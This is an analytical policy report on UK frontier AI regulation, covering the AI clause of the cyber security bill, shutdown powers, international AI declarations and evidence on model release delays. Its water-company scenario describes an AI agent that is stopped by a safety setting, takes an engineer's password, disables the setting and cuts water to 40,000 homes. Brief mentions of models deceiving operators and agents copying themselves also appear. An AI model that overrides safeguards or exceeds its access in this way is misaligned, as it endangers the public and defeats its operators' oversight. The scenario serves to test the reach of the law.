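Smith writes that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the model and its developer could both come under the bill as a critical supplier. The same could happen if the company has built its own system on an open-weight model. This reading goes well beyond the bill's original conditions. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may have no contract with the energy company and may not know that the company uses it. To treat such a developer as a supplier, the government would have to stretch or set aside the requirement of direct supply.

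The bill as introduced sets maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for others. An AI developer with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million if the higher maximum applied. The AI Act's limit for breaches by general-purpose model developers is 3% of worldwide turnover.

Ministers have left much of the detail for later, and Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. Secondary legislation is law that ministers make under powers in an Act, usually with much less debate than a bill receives. Until ministers make it, developers cannot know exactly what information they would have to produce, how quickly, or what a required test would involve.

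The bill was still before Parliament at the end of November, and the government still called it a bill in its account of Burnham's appearance before MPs on 30 November. Both Houses have to agree on the same text, so the Commons needs to accept the clause that ministers added in the Lords. The bill becomes an Act once the King approves it, and work on the regulations can follow. Nobody could yet use the power in early December 2026, although Burnham had told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

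### Foreign companies and parliamentary scrutiny

Smith objects that the clause would let the British state regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion and little democratic scrutiny. The government presents the clause as a way to understand incidents and protect essential services.

Smith is right about geography, because a critical supplier need not be British. But the power would be more effective against some developers than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices in London and many British customers, which gives them a reason to answer a British demand for information. A Chinese company that publishes an open-weight model and has no staff or income in Britain could probably ignore it.

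The government has a better case on the breadth of the power. The bill does not obviously cover the developer of a homework chatbot that no essential service uses. Even if a hospital used the same chatbot to draft letters, its failure would not stop treatment or disturb daily life in the area, but the failure of an agent that controls electricity supply could.

The bill depends on a link to an essential service. This limit is weaker for the largest developers, because a single critical use could be enough to bring one of their general-purpose models under inspection. For example, a test prompted by an incident at a power station might show that the model can deceive its operators, which would matter to all its users. The government could therefore use this clause to learn much about frontier AI beyond cyber security, but it would still not have a general right to test new models before release.

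The strongest complaint is about the lack of scrutiny. The bill had been in Parliament for eleven months when the clause appeared, so the MPs who examined the bill line by line in February never saw the clause. Narayan had promised on 12 October to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out. That left a week for such discussions before ministers published the amendment. Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it in either House.

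Parliament will see the regulations later, but it can normally only accept or reject them as written. Some peers were already worried about how much the bill left to ministers. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* includes a proposal by Clement-Jones to remove a power for ministers to change, by regulations, the rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny of codes of practice made under the bill. His amendment responded to a recommendation from the Lords committee that monitors powers given to ministers.

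### Orders to drop a supplier

In August, the government had proposed another power that could affect AI developers, although it was not written specifically for them. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a senior minister would be able to order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier on national security grounds. Ministers could also restrict the use of the supplier's products or have installed equipment disabled or removed. The power was modelled on the law Britain used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G networks.

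The August proposal allowed more secrecy than the Huawei law. Ministers would have to announce each order and name the company receiving it, but not the supplier. They would not have to send the supplier a copy, and could forbid the company to discuss the order. Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said the powers meant the government could act before a threat materialised.

An order under this power could make every water company in Britain stop using a particular AI model. It would not take the model off the British market, and ministers would need to show a national security reason. An AI agent's mistakes might not qualify as one. Within essential services, though, the power comes closer to the committee's missing "power to stop" than anything in the AI clause. A developer that did not know about the order would struggle to correct the fault that led to it.

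### Calls for an emergency shutdown

Some members of both Houses wanted ministers to be able to switch off dangerous AI directly. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, proposed a new clause on what he called "last-resort powers". ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text, under which regulations could allow a minister to shut down data centres, or AI systems they use or deploy, in an AI security or operational emergency. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict regulation, backed the proposal. Computer Weekly described it as meant for a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

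Peers took up the idea and by early September were calling for emergency powers that included an AI kill switch. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported the reply that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology. In November the business committee still listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among the ten gaps it identified.

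A British shutdown order can reach only what is in Britain, so closing a data centre near London would not stop a dangerous agent running from one in Virginia. Closing a British data centre could also cut off hospitals, shops and government departments that keep unrelated systems in the same building. Sobel's alternative of switching off a single AI system avoids this, but the minister would have to know which system was responsible and where it was running.

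The power would be most useful against an agent that had copied itself onto British machines, or a company that refused to switch off a system it was running in Britain. Both are unlikely at present, but there would be no time to pass a law if either happened. A narrow emergency power like this imposes little burden when unused, as long as a court can review each order quickly.

A more ambitious amendment on the list published in August, summarised in MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026), would require regulated AI services to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. No developer of a capable general-purpose model could prove this, because a model that can find a flaw in a water company's software for an engineer to fix can also find it for an attacker. Requiring evidence that a developer had tested its safeguards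 against known methods of attack would be more realistic.

### An AI agent at a water company

Suppose a British water company supplying a million people buys an AI agent to schedule its pumps. A British software firm sells the agent, which runs on an American developer's model. The agent's instructions are to cut the electricity bill. One night a safety setting prevents it from switching off a pumping station, so it finds an engineer's password, changes the setting and switches the station off. Forty thousand homes lose water for a day.

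Under current law, most of the duties fall on the water company. It must report the incident to its regulator within 72 hours if the effect is significant. In England, the Drinking Water Inspectorate can inspect the company's systems, demand documents and order improvements, and the company could face a fine of up to £17 million. The inspectorate could ask how the password was left where the agent could find it, or why nobody was monitoring the agent.

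The American developer has no corresponding duty to report. The AI Security Institute could ask it for the records of what the model did, and the developer might well agree, but it could also refuse or send only a summary. The Information Commissioner could demand answers if the agent had mishandled customers' personal data, but it had not. The police would have a crime to investigate if an outsider had tricked the agent. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes one such method, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Here the agent acted by itself, and nobody intended to break into anything.

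The water company could sue the software firm for breach of contract, and the software firm could try to recover its losses from the developer. A court might order the developer to hand over its records, but perhaps not for years. By then the developer would have replaced the model, and other utilities might have had the same problem without knowing its cause. If the model had failed this way in Germany and its developer had signed the EU's Code, the developer would have had two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office.

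If the bill and its regulations were in force, the water company would have to send a first warning within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The software firm would be a likely critical supplier, since it sells directly to the company and its agent can interrupt the water supply. If the firm managed the company's IT systems, it might also count as a managed service provider.

On Smith's reading, the regulator could also treat the American developer as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test the platform the agent ran on and make the developer test whether the model gets round safety settings in other situations. The developer could face sanctions if it refused. It might argue that it had supplied the software firm and not the water company directly. Whether it won would depend on the final wording, and a long dispute would delay the tests the government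 wanted.

If ministers decided that the model threatened national security, they could also use the August power to order water companies to stop using it. The developer could still sell the model to everyone else in Britain during the tests. It could also release a more capable successor without showing it to the government first, unless regulations under the new clause let the government demand tests of that model too.

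## International declarations that Britain signed and refused

While the frontier AI bill stalled, British ministers kept attending international AI meetings and signing most of the resulting texts. Nearly all of these texts are political statements that no court can enforce. The exception is a Council of Europe treaty, which Britain signed in 2024 but has not ratified. Britain's best-known decision was its refusal to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025.

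### The Paris summit

France and India jointly chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, continuing the series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. The French organisers moved the agenda away from the dangers of frontier models and towards jobs, culture, energy use and investment, and President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private money for AI in France. Keir Starmer did not attend and sent Peter Kyle.

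The Paris declaration's full title is *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its signatories agreed on six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without too much market power in a few companies
- good effects on work and employment
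- AI that is sustainable for people and the environment
- better coordination of international governance

They also welcomed a new platform for AI in the public interest and repeated an earlier promise to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI at the United Nations. In a short passage on safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there.

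The declaration set no deadlines, did not commit governments to pass laws or companies to test models, and had no procedure for checking whether anyone had acted on it. Countries could sign it without changing their policies, and they lost no rights by refusing.

About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China, India, Japan, Brazil, the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States were the only G7 members to refuse. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with both countries, signed.

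### Vance's speech and the two refusals

The US vice-president, JD Vance, spoke on the second morning and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He set out four aims for the Trump administration: keep American AI the world's standard, avoid regulation that could kill a new industry, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it good for workers. He complained about the cost to American firms of the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, and warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also advised other countries against relying on cheap technology from authoritarian states, which most listeners took to mean China.

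The United States then declined to sign. It did not publish detailed objections, but a text about inclusion, sustainability and a larger role for the UN had little in common with what Vance had just said.

Britain's refusal became public the same day. Starmer's spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because the text gave too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. Asked whether Britain was following Washington, the spokesperson claimed not to know the American reasons, and officials said the decision was based on the national interest. They also pointed out that Britain had signed two narrower agreements in Paris, on sustainability and on cyber security.

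Both British complaints are accurate. The signatories listed several forums for discussing AI governance without settling which should do what, and national security was not among their priorities. Others also thought the summit had achieved too little, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called it a missed opportunity, partly because it had given too little attention to security risks. The new name Kyle gave the AI Safety Institute three days later put national security first, which also fits the government's explanation.

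But these reasons do not explain the decision well. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had organised, was no clearer about who should govern AI. Governments regularly sign texts they find incomplete and publish a statement about what is missing. A year after the decision, Britain signed another broad, non-binding declaration in New Delhi, and this time the United States signed too.

Critics at the time suspected that the government wanted to please Washington. An unnamed Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little strategic room except to be "downstream of the US". Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact said the refusal risked Britain's credibility as a leader in safe AI. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped it did not mean that Britain was rejecting global governance. UKAI, a trade body for AI companies, cautiously welcomed the decision because it might make working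 with the Americans easier. No public evidence shows that Washington asked Britain to refuse. The critics' case rests on the timing and on the fact that the United States also refused, and it is persuasive mainly because every other close American ally at the summit was willing to sign.

### The wider record

| Text | Date | UK | US | EU | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | None |
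| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened 5 September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified | Signed | Did not sign | Binds those that ratify |
| Paris declaration | 11 February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed | Signed | None |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
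| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | On the list of 10 November | Did not sign | Did not sign as a body | Did not sign | None |

Britain hosted the Seoul summit jointly with South Korea. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The main declaration's title included the phrase "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", so Britain and the United States, then led by Joe Biden, had accepted the word "inclusive" nine months before the Paris summit.

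The Seoul summit also produced the most practical results of these meetings. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. They agreed to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Several leading developers met the deadline. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice later agreed to write a similar framework, which the AI Office can look at. The leaders at Seoul also agreed to link national testing bodies, which led to an international network that the British institute helped found.

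The Council of Europe, a 46-member body that includes Britain and is separate from the EU, drafted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Shabana Mahmood, then the justice secretary, signed it for Britain on the day it opened for signature. Countries that ratify the treaty must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, respect human rights when they use AI. Countries have more freedom in how they address other companies' use of AI. The treaty does not cover national security activities, and generally leaves out research on systems not yet in use.

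The treaty would therefore matter more for a welfare office that uses an algorithm than for a developer testing its next model. But it is the only text in the table that would oblige Britain to do anything. In mid-November 2026, more than two years after signing, Britain had not ratified it. A signature alone only requires a country not to undermine the treaty's purpose. The European Commission signed for the EU and planned to implement the treaty largely through the AI Act, which was already law. Britain would have to check whether its existing laws were sufficient.

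Almost 90 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It dealt mostly with access to computing power, skills, science and economic development, and its commitments were voluntary. The United States signed even though its delegation leader, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Its signature suggests that American objections in Paris had more to do with the wording, the politics of the occasion and the role of the UN than with signing any international text on AI.

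### The Paris Call

Macron held another meeting on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), around 50 people took part, many by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which deals much more directly with frontier AI than the 2025 declaration.

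The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They also agreed to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support tests by independent evaluators where "appropriate and proportionate". Governments promised whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns.

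Developers also promised to be able to shut down the models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The summer's attacks happened at this stage, which the AI Act may not cover, so the companies promised more in Paris than the Act clearly requires. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French policy group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak, and Google and Meta did not sign it.

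Official lists differ on whether Britain signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc reported the same six on the evening of 10 November. But the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the foreign ministry published that morning, names those six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

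The Dutch list, which includes Britain, is probably the correct one. According to a note on the Canadian page, the statement was still open to new supporters and its list was changing. The Canadian text also appears to be an earlier draft, because it leaves out "verification" from the areas where results are urgent. The Dutch version includes the word, as does the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) published by the Élysée, the French president's office. The Netherlands was also a signatory and had no obvious reason to add Britain by mistake.

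The British government's account does not settle the matter. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes how Andy Burnham thanked Macron, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and talked about international standards, but it does not mention a signature. Downing Street published it more than two hours before the Élysée released the text, so the omission is only weak evidence that Britain stayed out. Most likely, Burnham joined the discussion on 9 November and Britain added its name by the next morning. The government did not say why Britain was missing from the first list, though a late check of the wording by officials would be enough to explain it.

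If so, Britain had for once signed a text on AI that the United States had not. The commitments were easy for ministers to accept, because developers agreed to outside testing only in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which in Britain means voluntary access for the institute. The signatories also committed themselves to strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities", but Britain has no such authority for frontier AI.

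### The call that Britain did not join

Norway and Finland launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN General Assembly on 21 September. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that the text called for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory checks before release. Over 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news report. Britain was not among them on 22 September. The signatories of the Paris Call listed the Norwegian and Finnish initiative among the earlier work they were building on.

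Burnham agreed with the first demand and made it the centre of his own policy. Labour had promised the second in 2024, but Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected it in December 2026. Britain's absence from the international initiative after only one day does not prove that it had refused to join, but it is consistent with ministers' policy at home.

Burnham proposed a competing plan in his own speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, citing its alliance with the United States, its ties with the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil. A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same audience that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an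 issue for governments* described the two leaders as on a "collision course".

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026 at a Buckingham Palace reception, came from the King and a charity, not from the government, though some news coverage also credited Britain with them. King Charles invited AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises private discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks on a text. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants.

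The ten principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and prudence at the frontier as common sense. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", people should remain responsible for the most important decisions, and societies should share the benefits and burdens fairly. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that Burnham attended the reception with Demis Hassabis, who praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about human values.

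The companies conceded very little by agreeing to the principles. The principles do not define any dangerous capability, and it would be hard to prove that a company had broken the one on prudence. The Ditchley Foundation stated that the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system. The text has no parties, duties or penalties, so it has no obvious way to bind anyone, although LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called the principles' binding nature unclear.

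LaCasse also reported that the same companies had promised the White House that they would launch internal safety teams and arrange evaluations by outsiders by 31 December, and have internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. It was unclear what would happen to a company that missed the dates. Even so, outsiders can check whether a safety team exists on 31 December, which they cannot do with a principle about human dignity.

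Google agreed to the Dumfries House Principles but did not sign the Paris Call, in which developers promised outside testing and shutdown mechanisms. Google already submits models to the British institute and has signed the EU's Code, so not signing the Call may be a poor guide to how it behaves. The same may be true when a government does not sign a declaration.

### The plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, in 2027. At Labour's conference in the autumn of 2026 Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" there and then develop a "new global code", as Breese reported. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office called guardrails:

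- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other governments. This is probably the strongest part of the plan. Few countries can test a frontier model themselves, and a standard for running tests and reporting results would be useful even to countries that disagree about regulation.

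Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain would need the support of both the United States and China. The G20 includes both countries, while the Paris Call does not. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what its leaders agree. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could also pursue the Manchester Compact without the United States, but the compact would achieve much less because most leading developers are based there.

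American opposition may depend on how Britain words the compact. Trump's government rejects global governance, but it has asked its own companies for safety teams and outside evaluations, which is close to Burnham's third aim. Washington might accept a compact that asked each country to secure similar promises from its own developers, but it would almost certainly reject a new international regulator. China signed the broad declarations of Paris and New Delhi but none of the texts in the table that focus on frontier safety, so its agreement is also uncertain.

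The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for an international convention, a treaty that places legal obligations on the countries that ratify it. A G20 compact would be a political promise. The convention would also take longer, because governments would have to negotiate definitions, inspections and what happens when a country breaks the rules, and each country would then have to ratify the result. Britain's delay over the Council of Europe treaty suggests how long that can take. The two ideas are compatible if the compact comes first and governments use its testing standards in a later treaty.

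### Declarations and domestic policy

Whether a government signed these declarations is a poor guide to how it regulates AI at home. On the day the EU signed the Paris declaration, the Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to withdraw its proposal on AI liability. China signed neither of the Seoul texts, yet since August 2023 it has required many AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules are largely meant to control political content, but Britain has no comparable requirements.

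Ministers were still promising a frontier AI bill four months after Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris. Signing in New Delhi did not revive the bill. Reynolds rejected compulsory testing less than four weeks after the Paris Call.

A signature is better evidence of how a government wants other governments to see it. In February 2025 Starmer's government accepted being the only G7 member to join the United States in refusing to sign. In November 2026 Burnham's government was willing to sign without the United States, shortly before Britain took over the G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office also announced that the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. That money can pay for the tests that Burnham wants other countries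 to adopt.

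## Whether regulation would cost Britain access to the best models

When Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December 2026, his main reason was the risk of losing access to the best models. He told the BBC that a legal step could leave Britain having "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin. The argument depends on four claims:

1. Foreign companies make the best models.
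2. A British law would burden those companies.
3. They would respond by delaying their models in Britain or keeping them out.
4. The AI Security Institute would lose its early access to new models.

Reynolds relied on the first three. The concern for the institute came from officials the Guardian cited the same day. The argument could rule out any British law, however well drafted, until other countries passed their own.

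### Britain's dependence on foreign models

No British-owned company makes a leading general-purpose model, and Smith concludes that Britain is "dependent on access to US and Chinese models". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent decides where to sell Gemini. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services. If a developer withheld a model, an accountancy firm might lose a feature of its software, even if it had never known whose model the feature used.

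The dependence matters most in cyber security. Smith's example is a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. People using OpenAI's tools found it in October 2026. If attackers have such tools and British defenders do not, the attackers find the flaws first. Reynolds similarly warned that Britain could end up without the technology it needs to deal with the risks of AI.

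Losing American models would set Britain back by only months, because anyone can download the best Chinese open-weight models. The institute found that these were four to seven months behind closed frontier models in cyber skills. But this fallback may not be secure. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, notes that Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If Washington asked its allies to do the same, it would control both Britain's main supply of models and the substitute.

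Most of the economic benefit of AI does not depend on having the newest model on the day it is released. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, concludes that the gains come mainly from getting many organisations to use AI. A firm that has not yet started using it would lose little from a two-month delay.

### How heavy the burden would be

Ministers have conflated two kinds of law. According to Business Quarter, Reynolds warned against legislation designed to restrict the pace of development. He also rejected a legal duty of independent testing. Limiting how fast companies can improve their models would threaten the core of their business. Labour's short bill would only have required them to hand over their models to an institute that most of them already worked with.

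Developers would not have to pay for the tests. In a speech at the Doha Forum the day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, put the institute's annual funding at £80 million and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion. Staff time and legal advice would cost developers something, but they have already had to write safety frameworks for the EU and some American states.

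Differences between national laws would add more work. CSIS found that countries and American states still disagree on key definitions and on scope, and that such details have often held up legislation. If Britain gave companies 24 hours to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, while the EU's Code of Practice gives them two days, and the two defined "serious" differently, every developer would need a second procedure for the same event. Britain could avoid this by accepting the EU report.

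A testing law is most likely to cause delay if it includes a waiting period. If the institute had to examine a model for thirty days before it could be sold in Britain, a model ready on 1 March could not go on sale there until the end of the month. A company that wanted to launch in the United States on 8 March would have to make British customers wait or delay its American launch for the sake of a smaller market. A law that required companies to give the institute access but set no waiting period would not force this choice, although the institute might finish its tests after the release.

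*From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that overly strict and broad rules could deny British people the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce global risks, while having no rules would leave the country with "limited tools to defend them". One obligation it suggests is protecting models from theft, which developers already have a strong commercial reason to do.

### What 375 releases show

The most detailed evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's release in the EU and Britain with its US release. Where a model arrived late or never, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

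| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number, out of 375 | 41 | 26 |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays to the model ranked best at the time | One, of 71 days, on the web only | None |

GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases, which is almost certainly the sum of the EU and British cases. The rounded percentages give 41 EU cases and 26 British ones, a total of 67, and rounding easily explains the difference of one. If 68 were the number of separate models, no model could have been affected in both places, which is hard to believe when their data protection laws are nearly the same. A model affected in both places therefore counts twice, so fewer than 68 models were affected.

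The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. The chief cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have met more obstacles than text-only models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for local languages or an unfinished product. If regulation explained the same share of cases in Britain as in the whole dataset, it held back about 21 releases there in eight years, or fewer than three a year.

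The delays mostly affected models other than the most capable one. Britain never waited for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by combining their benchmark results. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on the model from the first day. Delays have also become rarer, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

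These findings support one part of Reynolds's argument, because companies do sometimes hold models back for legal reasons. Smith uses the 7% and 11% to argue against the AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. But Britain already has the law behind most of the delays, and neither the clause nor the promised bill would change it. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, the closest existing equivalent to a British frontier law, had delayed anything.

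### Limits of the study

The judgements about causes are tentative, because companies seldom publish their full reasons for a delay and may prefer to blame a regulator. In 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images and sound as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as SpaceWar reported. Meta had a real dispute with data protection authorities, but it was also campaigning for looser rules, and the statement served both purposes. The true number of cases caused by regulation could be lower than 56, or higher if some companies said a product was not ready when they were worried about the law.

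The study also leaves out some products that British users noticed were missing, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, which is not a language model. Sora was still unavailable in Britain and the EU in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) listed it with earlier delays to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. OpenAI released it in both at the end of February, less than three months after the American launch. In the headline percentages, a short delay counts the same as a permanent refusal, and the figures cover only four companies, all American.

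The most important limit is the period the data cover. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of it, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later.

The evidence since August is thin. In the first week of enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for the summaries of training data that developers must publish. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) records that many more developers had published one by then, and lists 20 models that seemed to lack one. Some companies had therefore responded to the deadline by publishing a summary, while others seem to have ignored it. Anthropic did keep one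 important model, Mythos 5.1, out of Europe in September, but it kept the model from Britain as well, and the reason lay in Washington. The Commission's first formal case against a developer will be a much better test of how companies react.

### Why Britain waited less than the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British copy are nearly the same law, so the gap between 7% and 11% probably comes from how regulators apply it. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slower answers about what the law means for training and running language models. *AI at risk in the EU*, an article from Cambridge University Press, also blames how EU authorities interpret the GDPR rather than the regulation itself, and finds that British governance allows "swifter and more consistent resolutions".

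Britain has one data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, while the EU has at least one in every member state. The authority in the country where a company has its European base takes the lead, but the others can object to its decisions. Most large American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission often has to satisfy its counterparts in Germany, France and Italy before a company can be sure of its legal position. An authority can also act alone in an emergency. Italy's regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in the spring of 2023, while British users kept the service.

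Meta planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts in both the EU and Britain. The privacy group Noyb had complained to authorities in 11 European countries by June 2024, according to IT Pro's *Meta delays plans to train AI using European user data*, and the Irish regulator, acting on behalf of the EU's authorities, asked Meta to wait. Carter's *Meta Delays AI Training in Europe Following Regulatory Concern* reports that the British regulator also asked for a pause. Meta stopped in both places, then resumed in Britain that September after making it easier for users to object. It did not start in the EU until May 2025.

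A frontier law with one regulator that answered questions quickly would probably cause fewer delays than the same law split among many regulators. In Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, asks policymakers to treat delays as one factor when they design and apply AI rules. GovAI did not conclude that Europe should avoid regulating.

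### The models that Washington withdrew

Britain lost access to two of the best models in June 2026 without passing any law. The US Department of Commerce, which administers export controls, required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. GovAI identifies them as Fable, which was widely available, and the version of Mythos that Anthropic supplied only to selected users.

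Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the University of Surrey, users in allied countries lost access without warning, and legal commentators noted that the United States had never before used export controls to restrict a live AI service. The controls had previously covered more tangible goods, such as advanced computer chips. A British company that had built a product on Fable had to move to another model or stop the service. The order made no exception for friendly governments, so on its face it also covered the British staff of the AI Security Institute.

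The US government lifted the controls on 1 July, less than a month after imposing them. But in mid-July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The next restriction came in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models,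 according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, offering it only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Andy Burnham and Donald Trump met in New York that day, two days before Politico revealed the request.

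The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its request that month. American developers could again give the institute early access without angering the White House. Kanishka Narayan was probably referring to these negotiations when he told Parliament on 12 October about efforts to keep access.

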